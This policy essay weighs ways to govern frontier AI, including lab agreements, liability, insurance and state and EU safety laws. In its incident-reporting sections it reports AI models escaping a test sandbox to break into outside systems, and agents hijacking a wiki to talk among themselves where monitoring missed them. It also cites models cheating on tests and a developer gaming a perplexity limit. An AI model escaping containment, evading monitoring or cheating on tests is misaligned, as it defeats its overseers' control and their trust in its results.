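Official encouragement doesn't remove the antitrust risk either. Oil companies that bought up surplus petrol to support prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known and approved, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting on 3 December. His agency is therefore unlikely to object to the auditors and board committees agreed there, but he can't stop a subscriber from suing. Companies face less legal risk when they jointly ask for a law, because the courts protect lobbying even when its aim is to reduce competition.

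A narrow exemption from Congress would remove the uncertainty about whether antitrust law allows AI companies to make safety agreements with each other. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could cover most of what the companies have agreed to so far, such as shared tests, incident reports and audits. It would help much less with an agreement to limit the models themselves.

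### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement under which the laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would rise over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

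The proposal would restore something like the fixed stopping points that Anthropic gave up in February. It also addresses Anthropic's reason for giving them up, because every laboratory would stop at the same point. The laboratories would all need to accept the same metric. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens,

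perplexity = (1/*p₁* × 1/*p₂* × … × 1/*p_N*)^(1/*N*)

If a model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity, and models could go below it only with approved safeguards.

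Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that an embedded assessor could measure in a few hours. Developers already know that it tends to fall steadily as they train larger models on more text, so they could predict when a model would approach a limit. It also measures the model itself, which is better than counting the computing power used to train it.

Anthropic took the idea seriously enough to publish its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on it but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For instance, a developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly without making it worse at hacking. Kaplan also thought a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying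 out tasks without improving its text prediction. Models would then gain dangerous abilities during the kind of training that OpenAI had not monitored until that summer.

Laboratories could combine perplexity with tests of particular skills, though this would bring back the disputes over thresholds that a single number was supposed to avoid. They would also need someone to enforce the limit, since a laboratory that secretly exceeded it could gain a lead over the others. If they enforced it themselves by withholding chips or cloud services from the offender, they would be organising a boycott of a competitor, which courts treat with particular suspicion under antitrust law. A government could set the same limit and punish breaches without this antitrust problem, but only for companies within its jurisdiction.

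## Making developers pay for harm instead of prescribing safeguards

Some people would let each developer choose its own guardrails and make it pay for the harm when those guardrails fail, because courts can already punish a careless developer without a new agency or an agreement among rivals.

The example of the $20 million guardrail, from the argument for public oversight, shows why liability is appealing. The developer would lose money by installing the guardrail as long as strangers bore most of the harm. If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, it would install the guardrail without any official telling it to.

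Courts use two main liability rules: strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, and negligence, which makes it pay only if it took too little care. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that either rule can lead firms to take the right precautions, as long as they can pay and courts judge correctly. But under negligence, a careful firm doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to cut back on risky activities. Shavell mentions research and development as something a negligence standard cannot easily cover. A developer might take proper care with each model and still build too many dangerous ones.

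### Shavell's four tests

Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which he circulated in 1983 and published in 1984. He proposed four tests:

1. Do the firms or the authorities know more about the risk?
2. Could the firm pay for all the harm it might do?
3. Might it escape being sued?
4. What does each system cost to run?

The answers differ between a chatbot that gives one person bad advice and a model that helps someone carry out a huge cyberattack or start an epidemic. In a current lawsuit over the first kind of harm, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

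A developer knows better than any official how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and what it would cost to prevent this. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that a regulator cannot see how firms differ and has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the others. If the danger is that terrorists will use a model to start an epidemic, the developer still knows its model best, but a government may know more about which weapons terrorists are trying to make. Liability works badly if the developer underestimates the danger, because it will take too little care even if it expects to pay for any harm.

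**Ability to pay.** OpenAI can afford to compensate one family, but a start-up that builds a medical or legal chatbot on its model may not be able to. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) warns of this problem with companies that sell legal help from AI. An epidemic could cost more than any developer owns.

Developers can escape suit for harm they cause. The woman's parents know which chatbot she used, but other victims may never learn that the advice was wrong, or may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Courts can correct for this by raising damages. If only one victim in four wins compensation, that victim would receive four times the harm under Shavell's formula. After a cyberattack, investigators may never find out which model the attacker used, especially if anybody can download it. Raising damages does not help in such cases if the developer could not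 have paid even the ordinary amount.

Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the two sides and the courts spend a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. But regulators have to check firms that never harm anyone, while courts examine a firm's conduct only after an accident. Shavell (2012) argues that courts can therefore examine each case more closely. This favours liability for medical advice, since inspectors could hardly follow millions of conversations. This advantage matters much less for an epidemic, because preventing one would justify even a large inspection budget.

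Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment need regulation. By his tests, courts should have the main role when a rich developer's chatbot gives bad advice, but liability alone protects poorly against an epidemic. His model also shows that combining liability and regulation is often best. If liability already leads many firms to do more than regulation requires, the regulator can set a lower minimum and burden the safer firms less.

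### A $2 billion developer and a $100 billion disaster

Lawyers call a firm "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what it owes its victims. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company cannot lose more than it has, so it may build a plant that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

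In Shavell's model, a firm that is choosing its precautions treats the cost of an accident as

*q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that someone sues successfully, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. For a developer with $2 billion that would certainly have to pay, a $100 billion disaster counts as a $2 billion loss. It takes account of only 2% of the harm.

Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1% a year, and the developer can buy a series of precautions that cost $8 million a year each. Each one halves the remaining chance:

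| Precaution | Yearly chance of disaster afterwards | Harm it prevents in an average year | What it saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | $500 million | $10 million |
| Second | 0.25% | $250 million | $5 million |
| Third | 0.125% | $125 million | $2.5 million |
| Fourth | 0.063% | $62.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Fifth | 0.031% | $31.3 million | $0.6 million |
| Sixth | 0.016% | $15.6 million | $0.3 million |
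| Seventh | 0.008% | $7.8 million | $0.2 million |

The first six precautions prevent more harm than they cost, but the developer buys only the first, which leaves the disaster 32 times as likely as it would be with all six. If the developer also had a 50% chance of not being sued, the first precaution would save it only $5 million, so it would buy none.

Shavell found that the negligence rule reduces this problem, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. In the example, a developer would need about $51 billion in assets before strict liability led it to buy all six precautions, but only about $26 billion under negligence. A developer with $2 billion would still choose to be negligent, because one precaution and the risk of bankruptcy would cost it $18 million a year on average, while six precautions would cost $48 million. A regulation that required all six would work better,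 because the developer would have to pay for them whether or not the disaster happened.

Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt them. Smaller developers' main assets were their staff and algorithms, which would be hard for victims to turn into money. A developer's high stock market value would not protect victims much either, because the share price would probably collapse after a disaster.

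### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to help prevent one. It can inspect the developer, charge less if the developer takes better precautions, or refuse to cover a developer that ignores its safety code. American car insurers funded a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

Suppose the law made the $2 billion developer buy $20 billion of cover, which is about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide to one company. If the insurer could see the precautions and priced them fairly, the fourth precaution would cut the yearly premium by $12.5 million and the fifth by $6.25 million. The developer would therefore take four precautions instead of one, making the disaster an eighth as likely as under liability alone. It would still skip two worthwhile precautions, because nobody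 would insure the other $80 billion.

The developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses above the developer's $2 billion, which would otherwise fall on the victims. Trout writes that existing policies probably cover most everyday harms from AI, such as false answers, though insurers are adding exclusions. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts and critical infrastructure failures, so they would not cover many of the worst disasters.

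Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance works. Trout cites a 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers by the economist Judson Boomhower, who found that an insurance requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental record. But an insurer can check an oil well more easily than it can tell whether a model has learned to deceive people. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory cover can make firms less careful if insurers cannot observe their precautions, because the insurer pays for accidents and the premium doesn't depend on how careful the firm is. The law could instead require developers to have enough assets to pay for the harm, but this might shut out small firms whose work was worth the risk.

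Because insurers also compete for customers, they may charge too little or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety. Trout wants the largest developers to share a single insurer, which would avoid this competition and could fund safety research without worrying that a rival would benefit. He would also bar a developer from meeting an insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would then be insuring itself.

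He expects insurance to help most with accidents that hurt strangers. His example, published seven months before the Hugging Face break-in, was a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Insurance would help less with deliberate attacks, because an attacker cannot insure his own crimes and does not care about the developer's premium.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

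The case over Sewell Setzer's death was an early test of whether developers can be liable for what their chatbots do. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of his mother's claims against Character.AI proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that the alleged harm came from its design rather than from the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

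Most of the newer suits are against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen filed on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, and Florida had already sued in June. Four of the others came from Tech Justice Law, a group that had already helped file a dozen suits against the company. Many of the private cases are now coordinated in a single California proceeding.

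One private suit concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). In another, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In a third, a pastor says that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The October suits are still far from trial.

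Companies have changed their products without waiting for verdicts. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it announced parental controls, which it introduced that September. The timing suggests that the suit mattered, but OpenAI also faced bad publicity and the threat of new laws, as Character.AI did when it restricted minors. After settlements and voluntary changes, other developers still don't know how much care a court would require of them.

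### Proving what caused the harm

A victim usually has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

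*Acting with AI* (2026) explains why AI makes foreseeability harder to establish. A developer cannot predict the particular false answer a model will give, and a user cannot predict every step an agent will take. A court could reply that the developer only has to foresee the general danger. OpenAI, for example, can foresee that people will ask about drug doses without predicting a particular wrong answer. That may be enough to show that the developer owed its users some care, but it does not settle how to divide the blame among the developer, the deployer and the user.

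A developer may also argue that a user who jailbreaks its model is responsible for any resulting harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer with weak guardrails could blame everyone who got past them. This limit is sensible, but the developer might still escape liability if the attacker could have got the same help from another model.

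*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reviews proposals to make such cases easier to win. Courts could accept less evidence, presume that a system was defective unless the developer proved otherwise, or make developers pay regardless of fault. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But courts could take such changes too far. If millions of sick people use a chatbot, some will die however good its advice is, and a developer that had to pay for those deaths might stop answering medical questions.

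The state attorneys general have avoided part of the problem. Their main claim is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not, which they can try to prove without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### Harm that money cannot repair

No payment can compensate someone who has died in an epidemic, but Shavell argues that liability exists mainly to prevent accidents, since ordinary insurance can compensate victims at much lower cost. Liability prevents accidents only if firms fear having to pay. A developer worth $2 billion couldn't pay the last $98 billion of a $100 billion disaster, so liability for that part gives it little reason to take more care.

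In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way to deter disasters too large for a developer to pay for. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Suppose a developer could pay only $2 billion of the damages from a $100 billion disaster, and 100 near misses happened for every such disaster. A court could spread the unpaid $98 billion across the near misses, adding $980 million to the damages for each. The developer could afford to pay that once, so it would have a strong reason to prevent near misses.

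However, nobody knows the true ratio of near misses to disasters, and a court that guessed badly could bankrupt a fairly safe company. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, but after a near miss that did $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be 98 times the compensation. Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses, unless the law required them to report such events.

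Courts can also order a company to change its conduct before a disaster happens. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a California court to do this in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that had acted without human control. They cited reports that one agent had entered an Australian government health database and another had sent false information to the Philadelphia police. If the groups win, a judge may have to decide which safeguards the developers need, with less technical help than a regulator would have.

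## Laws that require companies to write safety rules and keep them

A court usually orders new safeguards only after something has gone wrong. A legislature that wants precautions sooner may not know which ones to require, but it can make each company write its own safety rules and punish any company that breaks them. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier developers, and part of the EU's AI Act works similarly.

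### The state sets the aim and the company writes the plan

American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required every meat and poultry plant to work out where it could control contamination, set a limit at each of those points, keep records and correct any lapse. A plant does not need approval for its plan, but it breaks the law if the plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated meat.

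This is one of Coglianese and Lazer's main examples of management-based regulation. They think such regulation is most useful when officials cannot easily measure the result and firms also differ too much, or change too quickly, for one prescribed method to suit them all. Frontier AI meets the first condition, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. As for the second, developers probably resemble one another more than meat plants do, but their methods can change within months. The drawback is that officials who cannot measure safety will also find it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one.

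In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to pay for planning, then whether to carry out the plan. Suppose a developer spends $5 million studying its test environments and finds a fix that would cost $10 million, save the developer $2 million and prevent $50 million of harm to others. The fix would leave the developer $8 million worse off, so it will go ahead only if it expects to lose more than that by refusing. If the law required only the study, the developer would do the study well but not make the fix.

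If the fix saved the developer $12 million, the law would only need to require the study, because the developer would then make the fix out of self-interest. Massachusetts relied on such self-interest when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less but didn't require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of their ideas.

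A law could instead require developers only to follow whatever plans they make. A developer might then skip the study or leave the expensive fix out of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that most problems need both a duty to plan and a duty to follow the plan, along with officials who can check both.

The meat plants show how hard that is. When the department examined 47 plants closely in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Salmonella still fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat. Other changes may have contributed, but the figures suggest that even badly supervised plans can do some good.

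### What the laws require

The EU's law has applied to developers for longest, and New York's takes effect in January 2027:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds as California |
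| What they must write | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic risk, also risk assessments | A report on each new model; large developers must also publish a safety framework | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
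| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | The Department of Financial Services and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can do so. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model when it goes on the market and, in most cases, have outsiders evaluate the model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, while Meta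 refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine only if it also breaks the Act.

California's law comes closer to what Coglianese and Lazer describe. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks from the company's use of its own models. The developer must review it every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make false statements about whether it is following the framework, although the law excuses an honest and reasonable mistake.

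New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the penalties by 90 percent (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The reporting deadline stayed much shorter than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York's Department of Financial Services can also make detailed rules, so it may be able to respond to changes in the technology without a new statute (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

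The American fines are tiny for these companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion in the EU but only $1 million for a violation in California. If the developer in the earlier example had promised the $10 million fix and then skipped it, California's fine would have cost it much less than the fix. Bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, so the American laws depend heavily on someone noticing the breach and publicizing it.

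### Enforcement so far

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate, but it can now demand documents, gain access to models and fine companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, including how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. The AI Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those firms may be the first outsiders to notice that a developer's documentation is wrong.

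Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, about as many experts as CAISI's budget would cover. The Commission began expanding its enforcement team at the end of July, just as news of the summer's break-ins came out (Fortune (2026)).

Those break-ins became the first big test of the new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

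On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that officials wanted to know whether the models had reached any EU-based organisations. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

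The Act may not cover the break-ins. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI can argue that it meant the test to stay closed and that it never released the model mainly responsible. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this probably puts the case outside the Act's reporting rules.

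The Commission could answer that the models acted in the real world, whatever their developers intended. But the Act describes real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which sounds deliberate. A better argument may be that the companies badly assessed the risks of their internal research, which Bloomberg's sources thought could count as a breach. OpenAI's test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had duties concerning it.

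The exemption makes sense for a university or a start-up, which should be able to experiment without first notifying EU regulators. It makes much less sense for a frontier developer measuring how well its models can hack. Lawmakers could keep the exemption but exclude the largest companies' tests of dangerous abilities from it.

The first public dispute over California's SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nongovernmental group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated this coding model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model in case it acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

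### Incidents that companies may not have to report

The EU's Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property. Companies that sign the Code have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. No clear deadline applies when a model does something alarming that causes no harm.

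In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to communicate with each other, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it, and has since filed a report with the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI unduly delayed filing it.

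The duty to report also begins only when a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. And a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Outside researchers discovered the wiki, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected.

American state laws have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. There are four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, at the least a bodily injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

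1. The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. Its behaviour showed that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met, are less sure that the models deceived anyone, and think the third condition would be the hardest to prove. Officials might need the details a report is meant to supply in order to decide whether a company had to file one.

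Even the incident reports that the law requires can be very short. In California, a report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public cannot request a copy and will see only a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027.

Arnold and Llerena would make companies report events that change what officials know about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, before anyone is hurt. But models misbehave all the time. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every surprise would overwhelm the office that received the reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send less urgent information periodically. A rule could also require a prompt report whenever a model enters somebody else's system without permission.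 That would have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Anthropic found only a handful of cases among its 141,006 test runs.

### A company that writes weak rules and keeps them

Suppose one developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and another promises only to "consider appropriate testing". If both release an untested model, the first has broken SB 53 and the second probably has not. The law can therefore punish the company that promised more, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. SB 53 also would not stop a company from dropping an inconvenient promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

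The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that when a company writes its own rules, it can also claim to know what they mean. A court could reject OpenAI's reading, but an ambiguous sentence would make the attorney general's case much harder to win.

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The resulting California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would use their own expertise to manage the risks, but they would have to publish what they do, and outsiders would check it. The report favoured independent assessments, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. Publication puts some pressure on a company with weak rules, because customers and critics can compare its framework with those of its rivals.

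SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. An analysis by the California Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to use any. Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, though it may propose another reasonable schedule.

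From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits should catch companies that break their promises, if the auditors are willing to upset the clients who pay them. They will do less about weak promises, because the auditors check compliance. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals went further by requiring a state-authorised planner to certify that each company's plan met official criteria.

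A regulator could also deal with weak promises by reviewing the frameworks before they take effect. Coglianese and Lazer describe how Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the American authorities, which have fewer resources for the number of sites, check the plans afterwards. Cost is much less of an obstacle in AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A small expert team could read every framework and send back any that contains a phrase like "consider appropriate testing". The team would need to give its reasons in writing, so that officials could not use the review to extract unrelated concessions.

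In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still break the law. But the Act doesn't say how much risk may remain. Companies won't know how demanding this duty is until the AI Office has decided some cases, which is partly why the planned investigations matter.

### Washington or the states

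In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", which he wanted instead of "50 discordant State ones" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, but that July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

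The complaint that state laws are inconsistent is fairly weak for frontier models. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will meet the main requirements on which they differ. The complaint is stronger for laws on hiring software or companion chatbots, which affect many more companies and vary more. State laws also raise a democratic objection, because Illinois legislators are in effect setting audit rules for models used in all fifty states. Illinois accepted the case for uniformity within the state when it barred its cities from regulating AI.

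The federal government has advantages over the states here. Arnold and Llerena point out that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with national security threats, and that a report about a dangerous model does little good if it stays in a state office. California's legislators allowed the state's Office of Emergency Services to let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

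No federal rule yet requires developers to report AI incidents. Congress has not said what counts as an incident or who should investigate one, and the Trump administration's AI framework did not include a process for public reports, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the courts struck down the state laws now, developers in the United States would have no general duty to report even a catastrophe caused by their models.

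In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft law that included three years of preemption. The time limit was a concession to the states, which would get their powers back unless Congress acted again. But three years is a long time in AI, and no major developer had published a safety framework three years before the draft appeared. Whether the states should accept depends on what the federal law would require of developers. They would lose little if it required frameworks, audits and incident reports at least as strict as their own, and a lot if it relied only on voluntary cooperation.

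The debate later moved towards a federal minimum, which would protect people in states without their own law and let other states go further. Developers would still have to follow several sets of rules, but Congress could reduce that burden by making incident reporting uniform and leaving states free to add other duties, such as audits. A single system would help most with reporting, because an agency that received every developer's reports could notice when models at different companies were failing in the same way.

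## Medicines, aircraft and cars: approval before sale and its alternatives

State laws on frontier AI require a developer to publish its framework and file reports, but let it release its model when it chooses. In the United States, a drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. An aircraft manufacturer needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but its own employees do much of the checking. A carmaker needs no permission, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can make it repair cars it has already sold.

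| | Medicines | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Congress and the FDA | The FAA | NHTSA |
| Who tests | The company, under a plan the FDA has reviewed | The manufacturer, whose own staff check many of the results for the FAA | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests a sample afterwards |
| Who can stop sale | The FDA, before or after sale begins | The FAA, by refusing a certificate or grounding the aircraft | Nobody beforehand; NHTSA can order a recall |
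| What follows a failure | New warnings, more trials or withdrawal | An accident investigation, compulsory repairs or grounding | Free repairs and sometimes fines |

### Medicines: from honest labels to proof

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 Americans died. The 1906 law then in force dealt mainly with honest labelling and did not require safety tests. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had listed the ingredients correctly and broke the law only by calling the medicine an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs that contained alcohol.

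Congress responded in 1938 by making companies show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object in time, sales could begin. The FDA had almost no control over experiments on people, and a company did not have to prove that its drug worked.

The next disaster was thalidomide, a German sedative that caused thousands of birth defects in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the company had tested it inadequately. But the company had already given 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 American doctors, as Seidman (1977) recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten babies were born with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

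In 1962 Congress required companies to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement came from Senate hearings, begun in 1959, about expensive drugs that did little good. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. A Cato Institute (2024) article quotes two drug researchers who think the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. They may be right, but the rules did address human trials, through which the drug had reached American patients.

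A drug now goes through laboratory and animal tests, and then through trials on people:

1. In Phase I, researchers give it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a safe dose.
2. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work.
3. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, whom they assign to the groups at random.
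4. In Phase IV, after approval, they look for effects that the earlier trials were too small to detect.

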